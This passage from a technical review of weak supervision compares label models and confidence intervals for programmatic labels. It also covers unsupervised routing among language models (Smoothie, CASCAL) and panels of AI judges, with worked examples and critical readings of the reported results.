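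The clearest result in favor of features comes from WRENCH's sequence-tagging tasks, which involve marking names of people, diseases and the like in a text. The conditional hidden Markov model, a label model that combines the votes with BERT embeddings, had an average F1 of 66.3 over eight datasets, against 64.4 for majority vote and 61.9 for a similar model without the embeddings. Its lead over majority vote shrank to 0.9 points when a BERT tagger was trained on the labels, and to 0.5 with a smaller network, probably because an end model reads the input anyway. FABLE's experiments measure only the quality of the labels, so they don't show how much of its lead would remain after training an end model.

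Majority vote looks weaker with crowd workers. It ranked last in Herde and colleagues' study, however they chose the settings. But one of the three methods that consistently ranked well models each worker's accuracy by class only, so the study doesn't show that the gains come from modeling how accuracy varies with the input.

A model can also let accuracy vary between inputs without using their features. Wullschleger and colleagues tested models from educational testing that estimate each item's difficulty from the votes. In the simplest one, annotator j labels item i correctly with probability σ(θⱼ − βᵢ), where θⱼ is the annotator's ability and βᵢ is the item's difficulty. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 62% of the time at difficulty 1.5. On six crowdsourced datasets, these models inferred labels more consistently than most baselines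 but were not always the best choice. In the simplest model, a harder item lowers every annotator's accuracy but doesn't change their ranking, so the model could not represent the two-region example, where source 3 is the least accurate of the three in region A and the most accurate in region B.

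## Confidence intervals for labels when the sources' errors are not modelled

The label models described so far assume something about how the sources' errors are related, usually that they are independent within a cluster or subtype. If the assumption is wrong, the models' probabilities can be wrong by an unknown amount. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, by Álvarez, Mazuelas, An and Dasgupta (2025), makes no such assumption. Their method starts from a few facts about the sources, such as each one's average error rate, and considers every labeling of the dataset that fits those facts. For a group of inputs, it gives a range for the proportion that have a given label, such as 50% to 95% spam.

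### Every labeling that fits the known averages

A candidate labeling gives each input i a probability pᵢ(y) for every label y. If source j votes vᵢⱼ on input i, the candidate implies that this vote is wrong with probability 1 − pᵢ(vᵢⱼ). Averaging over all n inputs gives the error rate that the source would have if the candidate were true. The uncertainty set contains the candidates for which this rate is close enough to the estimated rate êⱼ:

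| (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − pᵢ(vᵢⱼ)] − êⱼ | ≤ λⱼ, for every source j.

The margin λⱼ allows for error in the estimate. The interval for a label in a group runs from the lowest to the highest average probability that any candidate in the set assigns to that label. Each endpoint is the optimal value of a linear program. A single input counts as a group of one.

The constraints don't restrict which sources err together or where they err. The set includes candidates in which a source is perfect on half the data and very inaccurate on the other half, as long as its average accuracy satisfies the constraints. The method therefore allows accuracy to vary with the input in any way, but does not estimate how it varies.

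### Where the averages come from

In the experiments, the error rates come from 100 randomly chosen gold labels. The margin is either the standard error of the estimate or a 95% Wilson interval, a common confidence interval for a proportion. A user with reliable prior knowledge of the sources could supply these numbers without gold labels.

Álvarez and colleagues also suggest that a user without labeled data can constrain the set with the rates at which sources disagree, which can be computed exactly from the votes. By the definition of the set, however, every candidate labeling comes with the same votes and therefore the same disagreement rates, so these constraints alone exclude nothing and every interval runs from 0 to 1. They become useful once the user knows at least one error rate. If source 1 errs on 10% of inputs and source 2 disagrees with it on 5%, source 2 must err on between 5%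 and 15%.

### A known average and an unknown region

Suppose a rule votes "spam" on 1,000 comments and is right on 90 of the 100 that have gold labels. Its estimated accuracy is 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points and a 95% Wilson interval from 83% to 94%. The table shows what this implies about the share of spam in regions of different sizes.

| Comments in the region | Accuracy known to be exactly 90% | Margin of one standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
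|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (all) | 0.90 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.83–0.94 |
| 500 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.74–1.00 | 0.65–1.00 |
| 200 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.35–1.00 | 0.13–1.00 |
| 100 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

Even if we know the rule's average accuracy exactly, the interval for its accuracy in a region of 200 comments is wide, because all 100 errors could fall there. In a region of 100 comments, the rule could be always right or always wrong.

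Adding sources narrows the range, but not always by much. In the earlier two-region example, suppose a user knows that the three sources are right on exactly 75%, 75% and 80% of the whole dataset, and sees all the votes in each region. The linear program can bound each source's accuracy in a region as well as the label probabilities, since both are averages over the unknown labels.

| | True value in A | Range in A | True value in B | Range in B |
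|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of source 1 | 0.90 | 0.65–1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.85 |
| Accuracy of source 3 | 0.80 | 0.64–1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60–0.96 |
| Share of positives when sources 1 and 2 vote positive and source 3 negative | 0.95 | 0–1 | 0.36 | 0–1 |

Source 1 cannot be more than 85% accurate in B because the sources often disagree there, and at least one of them is wrong each time they do. But the accuracy ranges for sources 1 and 3 overlap, so the user can't tell which is better in B. For the vote pattern in the last row, the interval covers every possible value in both regions.

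### The minimax prediction

To train an end model, a user needs one probability per input. The method picks the predictions with the lowest worst-case average log-loss over the labelings in the set. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, so it is large for confident mistakes. An and Dasgupta (2024) proved in *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* that these predictions are the labeling in the set with the highest entropy. The predictions are therefore as uncertain as the known averages allow, and they always lie inside the intervals.

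For two classes and constraints on error rates, the result is again a weighted vote that has one weight per source and ignores the input's content. The method differs from the standard label model in how it sets the weights. In the two-region example with exact averages, the weights are 0.96 for sources 1 and 2 and 1.39 for source 3. If source 3 votes negative and the others vote positive, the log-odds of a positive label are 0.96 + 0.96 − 1.39, or about 0.54 using unrounded weights, which gives a probability of 0.63.

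The triplet method gave 0.82 for the same votes. The minimax prediction is 0.63, which matches the best possible value without using the input, and it needs no model of the dependence between sources. The match would be less exact if source 3's accuracy also differed between regions. The minimax prediction is still far from 0.36, the correct probability in region B.

An and Dasgupta show that the extra log-loss caused by imprecise averages is at most proportional to the margins. The margins shrink with the square root of the number of gold labels, so halving this bound takes about four times as many labels. An and Dasgupta's version of the method mislabeled 24.3% of the YouTube comments when the averages came from 100 gold labels, and 7.3% when the averages were exact. Majority vote mislabeled 18.8%.

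### What the intervals guarantee

If every margin is at least as large as the error in its estimate, the true labeling belongs to the uncertainty set, and every interval for every group contains the true share of its label. If the margins all hold together with 95% probability over the draw of the gold labels, the intervals are all correct together with at least 95% probability. A user can therefore look at the results, choose a suspicious group and examine its subgroups without weakening the guarantee.

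The guarantee applies to the average over a group. An interval of 0.85–0.95 for 1,000 comments means that between 850 and 950 of them are spam, but a subgroup of 50 could contain no spam. The guarantee formally covers each single input too, but the interval for one input is almost always 0 to 1, because changing one label among thousands barely changes any average.

All the margins also have to hold together with 95% probability. The Animals with Attributes dataset (AwA), which Álvarez and colleagues use for most of their plots, has 36 sources. If each margin held with 95% probability independently of the others, all 36 would hold together only 16% of the time. A standard correction, which makes each margin hold with 99.86% probability, would widen the margins by a factor of about 1.6. Margins of one standard error would all hold together even less often, since each holds only about two-thirds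 of the time.

Sometimes no labeling satisfies all the constraints. At least one margin must have been too small, because the true labeling would otherwise satisfy them all. Álvarez and colleagues then widen the margins until the majority-vote labels fit. The set of allowed labelings is no longer empty, but it may still exclude the true labels.

### Results on eight datasets

The experiments compare the minimax predictions with majority vote and five label models: Snorkel, FlyingSquid, EBCC, a hyper label model (a pretrained graph network that combines votes) and AMCL. AMCL is another minimax method and the only baseline that also uses the 100 gold labels. The experiments do not include Liger, WeaSEL or FABLE. In the table, OBS contains computer-network records and Cardio contains fetal heart recordings.

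| | Majority vote, error | AMCL, error | Minimax, error | EBCC, log-loss | AMCL, log-loss | Minimax, log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA | 1% | 2% | 1% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| OBS | 28% | 28% | 27% | 2.23 | 8.73 | 0.61 |
| Cardio | 35% | 3% | 3% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | 29% | 31% | 29% | 0.73 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Yelp | 32% | 38% | 28% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Basketball | 25% | 12% | 11% | 0.45 | 1.52 | 0.39 |
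| SMS | 32% | 45% | 8% | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| DomainNet | 46% | 37% | 37% | 1.80 | 5.43 | 1.11 |

The average error is 18% for the minimax predictions, 24.5% for AMCL and 28.5% for majority vote. Most of the lead over AMCL comes from SMS, where the comparison is unfair because the rules abstain on nearly every message. AMCL cannot handle abstentions, so the researchers replaced them with random labels. On the four datasets where sources never abstain (AwA, OBS, Cardio and DomainNet), the minimax and AMCL errors differ by at most one percentage point.

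The minimax predictions have a clearer advantage in log-loss, where they avoid the extreme overconfidence of some other methods. On OBS, a constant prediction of 0.5 would score 0.69, better than EBCC or AMCL. But the minimax probabilities are also not well calibrated, with a calibration error of about 17 percentage points on average and 30 on SMS.

To test coverage, Álvarez and colleagues plotted intervals for groups of AwA and IMDB inputs. They grouped the inputs by predicted probability or, on AwA, by the share of sources that voted for a label. Even with margins of one standard error, the intervals contained the true share every time. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the groups overlap heavily and majority vote is already 99% accurate on AwA. None of the groups depends on the content of the inputs, so the plots don't test whether the intervals can locate a topic or style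 on which sources fail. The intervals narrow as sources are added and as the margins get smaller. Álvarez and colleagues plotted the widths but did not tabulate them, and they acknowledge that the intervals are not tight for small groups or with few sources.

### From averages to individual inputs

A source's average error rate can determine individual labels if the user also restricts how labels may vary between inputs. In *Learning from Weak Labelers as Constraints*, Agrawal, Pukdee and colleagues (2025) train a classifier that may contradict each source j on at most a given share ηⱼ of its votes. They prefer the simplest classifier that satisfies these bounds.

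Suppose inputs lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, a source votes "positive" on all of them, and the best classifier contradicts at most 10% of those votes. If the user knows that this classifier splits the line at a single point, the split must lie within 0.1 of an end, so the best classifier must label every input between 0.1 and 0.9 positive. Without the restriction to a single split, the 10% could lie anywhere and no individual label would be certain. Agrawal and colleagues define the agreement region as the inputs on which all classifiers that satisfy the restrictions agree. They prove that the learned classifier matches the best one there, provided the best one satisfies the restrictions.

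They also show that conflicts between sources can strengthen the guarantee. Suppose one source votes "spam" on half of the inputs, another votes "ham" on half, and both vote on 10%. The user knows that each source is wrong on at most 15% of its votes. If the sources are considered separately, the learned classifier could differ from the best one on up to 33% of the inputs with votes. But where both sources vote, any classifier must contradict one of them, which uses up much of the permitted disagreement and lowers the bound to 22%. This bound is also an average, so the disagreement could be concentrated in one region.

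On eight text datasets, error bounds estimated from 100 gold labels gave an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 63.4% for majority vote and 61.3% for training on those 100 labels. Bounds computed from the full labeled training set raised accuracy only to 71.8%. More precise average error rates evidently add little here, although training on all the true labels reached 80.5%. Many sources vote too rarely for a sample of 100 to measure their error rates. On one dataset, the average source votes on about 1% of inputs, so Agrawal and colleagues combine the sample with a prior guess about error rates. Such a guess can work well in training, but it would not support a confidence interval's guarantee.

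### Reading a wide interval

A wide interval means that the votes and known averages leave the labels in a group uncertain, so the user should not rely on a precise probability there. Small groups have wide intervals even where every source is excellent, as in region A above, so a wide interval does not imply that the sources are bad, and widths are comparable only between groups of similar size.

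A narrow interval is more informative because it holds regardless of how the sources' errors are correlated. If a label model assigns probabilities above 0.9 to a group whose interval is 0.5–0.7, the model is overconfident there, provided the margins hold. The intervals also allow for sources whose accuracy falls below chance in one region, but Liger's estimates from agreement within clusters cannot.

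Ranges can stay wide even when a user knows exactly how the votes relate to the labels over the whole dataset. Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023) bounded the accuracy of end models under this condition in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*. For a news classifier that was 80% accurate, the bounds were 46% and 95%. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for panels of language models. Without independence, the panels yield only bounds, and computing those bounds requires limits on the models' error rates that have been validated with outside data.

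Gold labels from the region itself are the most direct way to narrow an interval. If the user knows only the overall accuracies, sources 1 and 2 could be right on 15–100% of the inputs in region B where source 3 disagrees with both of them. Knowing each source's exact accuracy in B narrows the range to 20–60%, and the true value is 36%. The constraints could include such regional accuracies, although Álvarez and colleagues did not test this. Each region would need its own gold labels, and in this example the user still could not tell which side is usually right, because the interval includes 50%.

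## Scoring language models on each prompt without labels

The methods so far count how often sources agree, which works only when the sources choose from a fixed list of labels. Two language models that summarize the same article will almost never write the same text, even if both summaries are good. *SMOOTHIE* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how close the answers are to each other. It treats each language model as a source and the embedding of its answer as its vote. It scores the models without gold labels and returns the answer of the model with the highest score. Choosing a model for each prompt is called routing.

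### Distances in place of votes

For a prompt x, let λᵢ be the embedding of the prompt followed by model i's answer. Let z* be the embedding of the prompt followed by a reference answer, which the user does not have. Smoothie assumes that

Pr(z*, λ₁, …, λₘ | x) = (1/Z) · exp[ −Σ θᵢ(x) · ‖λᵢ − z*‖² ],

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number θᵢ(x) is model i's quality score on x. The higher it is, the less likely the model's answer is to lie far from the reference. Under this formula, the error vectors λᵢ − z* are Gaussian with mean zero, and one model's error is independent of another's.

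Let eᵢ be the expected squared distance from model i's answer to the reference. It equals d/(2θᵢ), where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, so a low error means a high score. Nobody can compute eᵢ directly, but the distance between two models' answers is observable. The difference between two answers is the difference between their error vectors. Squaring it gives the two squared errors minus twice the product of the error vectors, and that product averages zero when the errors are independent with mean zero. Writing δᵢⱼ for the expected squared distance between the answers of models i and j,

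δᵢⱼ = eᵢ + eⱼ.

As in the triplet method, three models give three equations in three unknowns, and the solution for the first is

e₁ = (δ₁₂ + δ₁₃ − δ₂₃)/2.

Suppose the squared distances are 5 between models 1 and 2, 5 between models 1 and 3, and 2 between models 2 and 3. Then e₁ = (5 + 5 − 2)/2 = 4, while e₂ and e₃ are both (5 + 2 − 5)/2 = 1. Model 1 is far from the other two, which are close to each other, so it gets the lowest score.

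With more than three models, Smoothie applies the formula to each model with every pair of others. If it averaged the resulting errors, the ranking would depend only on the total squared distance between each model's answer and the others, and the top-ranked model would be the one whose answer is closest to the center of all the answers. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of ways to combine language models, accordingly places Smoothie among the methods based on majority voting.

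The published algorithm averages the scores rather than the errors, which can change the ranking. Suppose three answers lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. The estimated error is 2 for each outer answer and (1 + 1 − 4)/2 = −1 for the middle one. The middle answer's score is therefore negative, so the algorithm would rank it last. The paper's appendix instead describes choosing the lowest estimated error, which would rank it first. Negative estimates are most likely when the distances come from very few prompts.

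### When two models make the same mistake

Now suppose that models 2 and 3 give identical wrong answers with a true error of 4, while model 1 has a true error of 1. If model 1's error is independent of theirs, it lies at a squared distance of 1 + 4 = 5 from each of them. The distance between models 2 and 3 is 0. The formula gives

e₁ = (5 + 5 − 0)/2 = 5, and e₂ = e₃ = (5 + 0 − 5)/2 = 0.

The best model now ranks last, and the two wrong ones appear to be perfect.

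The errors don't have to be identical for this to happen. Let c be the average product of the error vectors of models 2 and 3. The distance between those models falls by 2c, which raises the estimate for model 1 by c and lowers the estimates for the other two by c each. In this example, the ranking reverses once c exceeds 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.375 between the two models' errors. As with the triplet formula for categorical votes, more data would not correct an error that the models share.

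An error that all the models share equally lowers every model's estimated error by the same amount, so the ranking stays correct but all the models look better than they are. Smoothie can therefore pick the best model on a topic where none is reliable, without its scores showing this.

Guha and colleagues name the independence assumption as a limitation. They also note that embeddings may capture only some aspects of meaning. For example, two answers that differ only in a date may have very similar embeddings even though one is wrong, and a correct answer in an unusual style may lie far from both.

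### One score per model

The global version of Smoothie averages the distances over the whole dataset, so each model gets one score. Guha and colleagues tested it on seven tasks: two kinds of news summary, reading comprehension, trivia questions, two tasks that turn structured data into text, and extracting defined terms from legal writing. They used one group of four models with about 3 billion parameters, including Pythia and Dolly, and another of five with about 7 billion, including Llama 2 and Mistral. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are now several generations old.

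Smoothie gave its highest score to the best model on 9 of the 14 combinations of task and model group. Random guessing would find the best model about three times. The rank correlation between Smoothie's scores and the models' true quality averaged 0.72. In a larger test with 50 random groups of four to seven models on each task, Smoothie found the best model 60% of the time and one of the best two 83% of the time.

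The paper reports gains of up to 12 points in accuracy over picking a model at random. The average gain is 6.6 points on the three tasks scored by accuracy and 2.4 points on the other four, which are scored by ROUGE-2, a measure of how many word pairs an answer shares with the reference.

A user could also pick the model that does best on 50 gold-labeled examples. Smoothie did better than this method in nine of the 14 cases, but with the smaller models it was 5.7 points worse on reading comprehension and 6.6 worse on trivia. On trivia, the model it chose was slightly worse than the average model in the group.

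The results on general instructions were more mixed. For AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4, the researchers drew ten groups of five models from a pool of ten. Smoothie found the model with the highest win rate in eight groups, and its choices had a win rate averaging 15 percentage points higher than random choices. But the rank correlation was only 0.46, so the scores were much better at finding the top model than at ordering the others.

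### A score for each prompt

The local version finds the n₀ prompts most similar to x, averages the squared distances over only those prompts, and applies the same formula. Like Liger, it assumes that a source's quality changes gradually across an embedding space. Each prompt has its own neighborhood, so there are no cluster borders.

For the main test, Guha and colleagues mixed tasks into two datasets, one with the three tasks scored by accuracy and the other with the four scored by ROUGE-2. In the table, "labeled neighbors" picks the model that did best on the 20 prompts most similar to the new one, out of 50 with gold labels. "Reward model" is PairRM, which was trained on preference data to compare answers.

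| | Random model | Best single model | Labeled neighbors | Reward model | Smoothie, global | Smoothie, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B models, accuracy | 48.7 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 51.3 | 58.7 |
| 7B models, accuracy | 65.4 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| 3B models, ROUGE-2 | 17.0 | 18.1 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| 7B models, ROUGE-2 | 25.0 | 26.4 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 26.1 | 26.9 |

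The local version scored highest in every row of the table. The paper reports that it beat the global version by up to 7 points, unsupervised baselines by up to 10 and supervised ones by up to 5. The table shows larger accuracy gains over the global version than the paper reports, at 7.4 and 8.5 points, but ROUGE-2 gains of only 2.1 and 0.8. The local version beat the better of the two supervised baselines by 0.7 to 4.8 points.

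These baselines are also easier to beat than they sound. The only unsupervised baseline besides the global version is random choice. If the labeled-neighbors baseline's 50 examples are spread evenly over three or four tasks, any 20 of them must include prompts from more than one task, so this baseline can hardly distinguish between tasks. With the 7B models, the local version's 8.5-point gain over the global version mostly reflects the global version's poor result, which was 6.7 points below the best single model. The local version scored 1.8 points above that model.

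Their blog post, *Smoothie* (2024), adds that the local version chose the most accurate model for over 75% of the prompts in the mixture scored by accuracy. Since each answer is either right or wrong, all models that answer a prompt correctly tie for most accurate. The figure therefore means little more than that over 75% of the chosen answers were correct.

### Task differences or finer ones

A local score could help by detecting which task a prompt belongs to, so that summaries go to one model and trivia questions to another. A user who already knows the task doesn't need this. The score could also detect differences in a model's performance within a task, such as when it answers sports questions well but history questions poorly.

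The paper's single-task results allow a rough test, because running the global version separately on each task uses only the task's identity and no finer information about the prompt. The table compares the average of those results with the scores on the mixed data.

| | Global, tasks mixed | Global, each task separately | Local, tasks mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B models, accuracy | 51.3 | 51.4 | 58.7 |
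| 3B models, ROUGE-2 | 18.1 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
| 7B models, ROUGE-2 | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.9 |

The table omits the 7B models' accuracy because the two sets of results do not match. Random choice averages 61.9 in one and 65.4 in the other.

Knowing the task explains the entire gain for the 3B models on ROUGE-2, but almost none of the gain on accuracy. Part of the difference in accuracy could come from the global version's poor choices on reading comprehension and trivia, but picking a model for each task with 50 gold labels would still average only 55.2. The local version must have gained by choosing different models for different prompts within a task.

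This doesn't show that the local version learned where each model is reliable. The best neighborhood size was n₀ = 1, and performance fell steadily as n₀ rose to 100. If neighboring prompts were informative about a model's quality, averaging over several should help at first by reducing noise. A simpler explanation is that the single "neighbor" is the prompt itself. In that case, the local version picks the answer closest to the others on that prompt, much like a majority vote on one question, without estimating a model's quality across similar prompts.

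The paper is inconsistent about whether a prompt belongs to its own neighborhood. Its definition excludes the prompt, but its appendix likens the version with n₀ = 1 to an earlier method that selects the answer most similar to the other answers, and the blog post describes n₀ = 1 as the case where only one test prompt is available. Both descriptions make sense only if the neighborhood includes the prompt itself.

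Scoring a model from a single prompt is more reasonable with embeddings than with binary votes, because under Smoothie's assumptions each dimension of the embedding acts as a separate observation. With 768 dimensions, one squared distance would typically fall within about 5% of its expected value. In practice, one wrong fact can shift many dimensions together, so a single prompt provides much less evidence than those assumptions imply.

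A variant that clearly excludes the prompt's own answers gives some idea of how much neighbors contribute. It computes its scores from the 20 nearest of 250 separate prompts that the models have already answered, which saves computation because only the chosen model has to answer the new prompt. Compared with the global version, accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the 3B models and rose by 4.4 for the 7B models, while ROUGE-2 rose by 0.7 and fell by 0.1, respectively. Most of the local version's gain disappeared. Some of the loss may come from the larger neighborhood, but the result fits the view that agreement on the prompt itself produced most of the gain.

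In an experiment on prompt wording, each dataset contained only one task, and the sources were three to five versions of a prompt for the same language model. Across 14 combinations of task and model, the local version did better than the global one in five, worse in eight and equally well in one. On trivia questions, it was 4.0 points worse with one model and 7.4 points worse with the other. As in the Embroid experiment, the prompts probably share errors, which makes this a hard test, but the results provide no evidence that finer scores help within a task.

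### Tests and extensions since 2025

Later researchers have mostly used Smoothie as a baseline. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) uses an unsupervised process modeled on peer review to select answers, and reports significant improvements over the global version of Smoothie on four datasets.

*Routing with Generated Data* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CASCAL, a system that directly tries to find each model's local strengths for users who have neither gold labels nor real prompts. A language model first generates practice questions from a description of each task. CASCAL scores each model by how much support its answers have among the other models, weighted by confidence. It then clusters the questions by their embeddings and ranks the models within each cluster. A new question goes to the top three models for its cluster, which vote on the answer.

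Niu and colleagues tested two groups of six models. Those in the first group, such as GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3, have 27 to 120 billion parameters, and those in the second have fewer than 10 billion. The table gives average accuracy over four difficult benchmarks and lists the generators in order of strength, from Gemini 2.5 Flash to a small Exaone model. The comparison method is the variant of Smoothie that learns from separate prompts, used with a vote of its top three models.

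| Source of practice questions | Large models, Smoothie | Large models, CASCAL | Small models, Smoothie | Small models, CASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.9 | 63.1 | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.2 | 61.1 | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.4 | 45.3 |

CASCAL was better in every case, but it changes the scoring as well as adding clusters, so its lead doesn't show how much local scores help. On the large models, it was also the only method that consistently matched or beat a vote of three randomly chosen models, which suggests that routing without labels can do worse than not routing.

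Gold labels still helped. With real practice questions and a single chosen model, CASCAL scored 62.2% on the large models, while a version that ranked the models in each cluster by their true accuracy scored 65.7%. Routing is hard even with labeled data. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. Many performed alike, and several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. All scored far below an ideal router that always picks a model with the right answer.

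*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favorable test of Smoothie, using nine models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 mostly multiple-choice questions. The global version scored 66.3% and the local version 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for majority vote and 75.0% for the best single model. Local scores therefore gave worse results than global scores, though embeddings may be a poor way to compare single-letter answers.

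The models chosen by the global version averaged 1.5 billion parameters, and its accuracy was close to the 66.5% of a Qwen model of that size. The best model was a larger Qwen model. Six of the nine models were from the Qwen family, so their agreement with each other may have favored a mid-sized one.

Rozza and colleagues' own method goes back to estimating one reliability per model. It applies a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's algorithm to unlabeled answers, and combines the answers instead of choosing one model. It scored 72.3% with one answer per model and 76.9% with eight samples per model, which show how each model divides its answers between the options. The second score is about the same as with weights set using gold labels.

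Letting the reliabilities differ by task raised accuracy to only 77.3%, although the models' strengths differed greatly. The best model overall was right on 76.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 57.5% of the arithmetic problems, while another scored 38.3% and 74.2%. The gain was small partly because only 120 questions involved arithmetic. Even if the whole gain came from those questions, accuracy on them would have risen by about five points.

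The method's result also depends on where its algorithm starts. With one answer per model, a second solution fits the votes better than the one Rozza and colleagues used, but it gives the strongest models very low reliabilities and is right on only about 9% of questions. The algorithm did not reach this solution from the default starting point when run on the full group of models. A user could not tell from the fit alone that the solution is wrong, but could notice that its answers rarely match the majority's.

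The models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Adding a shared source of error to the statistical model did not help, and with eight samples it slightly lowered accuracy. The method's average confidence in its chosen answers was 99.1%, but only 76.9% of them were right.

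## Panels of AI judges whose reliability varies with the item

Developers often use a language model, usually called a judge, to grade another model's answers or label its training data. A judge is a labeling function that rarely abstains and has no readable rules to show where it is unreliable. Knowing which items it gets wrong would therefore be especially useful, but a developer with only one judge can't use methods based on agreement between judges.

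### Why one judge is not enough

Two judges aren't enough either, since one with 95% accuracy and one with 70% agree as often as two with 80%. The minimum is three judges with independent errors. A developer with one judge has to either add others, using different models or prompts, or check its answers against gold labels.

The easiest way to get more votes is to sample the same model several times, but these samples share the model's errors. Suppose each sample is correct with probability 0.9 on 70% of items and 0.1 on the other 30%. The model's overall accuracy is then 66%. Two samples agree 82% of the time on both kinds of item, so the average product of their votes is 0.64. From this, the triplet formula gives an accuracy parameter of 0.8, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 90%. This estimate measures how often the model gives its usual answer to an item, and more samples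 would only make that measurement more precise.

Using different prompts with one model helps only if they change which items the model gets wrong. In the Embroid experiment, weighting three prompts by accuracy barely beat a majority vote.

A model's consistency still gives some information about whether its labels are correct. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) filters a model's labels by consistency, and the remaining labels become more accurate as the threshold rises. But without gold labels, a user can't tell how accurate the labels are at any given threshold. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also point out that self-consistency and similar signals are often miscalibrated on complex tasks, where they give high confidence to fluent but incorrect answers.

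### A panel that takes the text into account

*IFRS Compliance Verification* directly tests a panel whose votes count differently depending on the item. Each item pairs a requirement from the International Financial Reporting Standards with a paragraph from a company's financial statements, and is labeled "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". Three models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) labeled 20,000 pairs and agreed unanimously on 11,161. Human analysts who could not see the models' answers then labeled 8,837 of the rest. The main results cover only these disagreements.

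GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" on 95.5% of these items, while the analysts chose that label for 15.8%. This bias lowered the majority vote's score below that of Gemini alone. Dawid-Skene did no better than majority vote, which the study attributes to having too few judges to estimate a full confusion matrix for each.

The study's own method trains a classifier on the analysts' labels. For each pair, the classifier receives 1,565 numbers. Of these, 29 summarize the judges' answers, including the probability each judge gave to each label and how much the judges disagreed. The other 1,536 are an embedding of the requirement and the paragraph. The classifier consists of gradient-boosted trees, small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. A tree can split on the text first and on Gemini's answer second, so the same answer can count for more on one kind of requirement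 than on another. In each of five rounds, the trees were trained on about 7,000 of the analysts' labels and predicted the rest.

The table gives weighted F1, which is the average of the three labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is. MACE is a label model that uses the votes to estimate one fixed reliability for each judge.

| | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.671 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 0.713 |
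| MACE | 0.722 |
| Trained classifier, judges' answers only | 0.727 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the human labels | 0.755 |
| Trained classifier, judges' answers and text | 0.808 |
| Same classifier after tuning | 0.817 |
| Correct judge chosen for every item | 0.949 |

The human labels alone helped little, since a classifier that used them without the text scored only half a point above MACE. Adding the text raised the score by 8.1 points. The final probabilities were also better calibrated than the average of the judges' probabilities, with an average error of 6.8 percentage points compared with 29.0.

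The last row shows how much a perfect choice of judge could improve accuracy. At least one judge was right on 95.2% of the disagreements, but the majority was right on 64.1%. So on about 31% of the disagreements, the majority outvoted a judge that was right.

### Two ways the text can help

The study concludes that the best model to trust depends on the content. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a classifier can also predict the label directly from the text, as with Liger's clusters. For example, a requirement about leases rarely applies to a paragraph about revenue, and a classifier can learn that without learning anything about the judges.

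The BERT result suggests that this direct effect is large. BERT apparently used only the text, yet it scored higher than every method that used only the judges' answers. The classifier that used both did better still, so the judges clearly add something, but the fair comparison would be with the same trees trained on the embedding alone. Comparing the classifier with a version that used the text to predict the label but kept each judge's weight fixed would isolate the value of item-dependent reliability.

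Several details also make the 8.1-point gain hard to interpret. The full classifier gives rarer labels extra weight during training, and without this its score falls below 0.75. It is unclear whether the version without text used the same weighting. The researchers tuned the classifier on the same data splits they used for the final score, and a later rerun reached 0.813. The splits can also put the same requirement in both training and test data. The 8,837 pairs cover at most 1,981 requirements, an average of more than four pairs each, so the trees could learn that a particular requirement seldom applies.

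The human labels are noisy too. On a sample that three analysts labeled independently, pairs of analysts agreed 65.8% of the time on average. Most other items had a label from only one analyst.

The lack of human checks on the unanimous items is a bigger gap. These items make up more than half of the dataset and would include any errors shared by all three judges. The trained classifier agreed with the unanimous label on only 66.3% of them. Its training data included no unanimous votes, so the classifier may be wrong, but nobody can tell without human labels.

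### Cues that several judges share

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) address shared errors that arise when the same cue, which they call a confounder, affects several judges to different degrees. Answer length is a confounder if judges give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality.

Suppose judge 1's score is Q + C and judge 2's is Q + 0.5C, where Q is quality and C is the effect of length. Their average contains 0.75C, but subtracting judge 1's score from twice judge 2's leaves Q. If the scores also contain random noise, this combination has five times the noise variance of a single judge. If length affected both judges equally, no combination could remove C and keep Q.

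CARE has to estimate these effects from the scores alone. It starts from the precision matrix, the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which Zhao and colleagues split into S − L. The matrix S is sparse (most of its entries are zero) and represents direct links between particular judges. The matrix L has low rank and represents the influence of a few hidden factors on many judges. CARE-SVD, the version for continuous scores, treats the strongest factor in L as quality and the others as confounders, then weights the judges by their connection to the quality factor.

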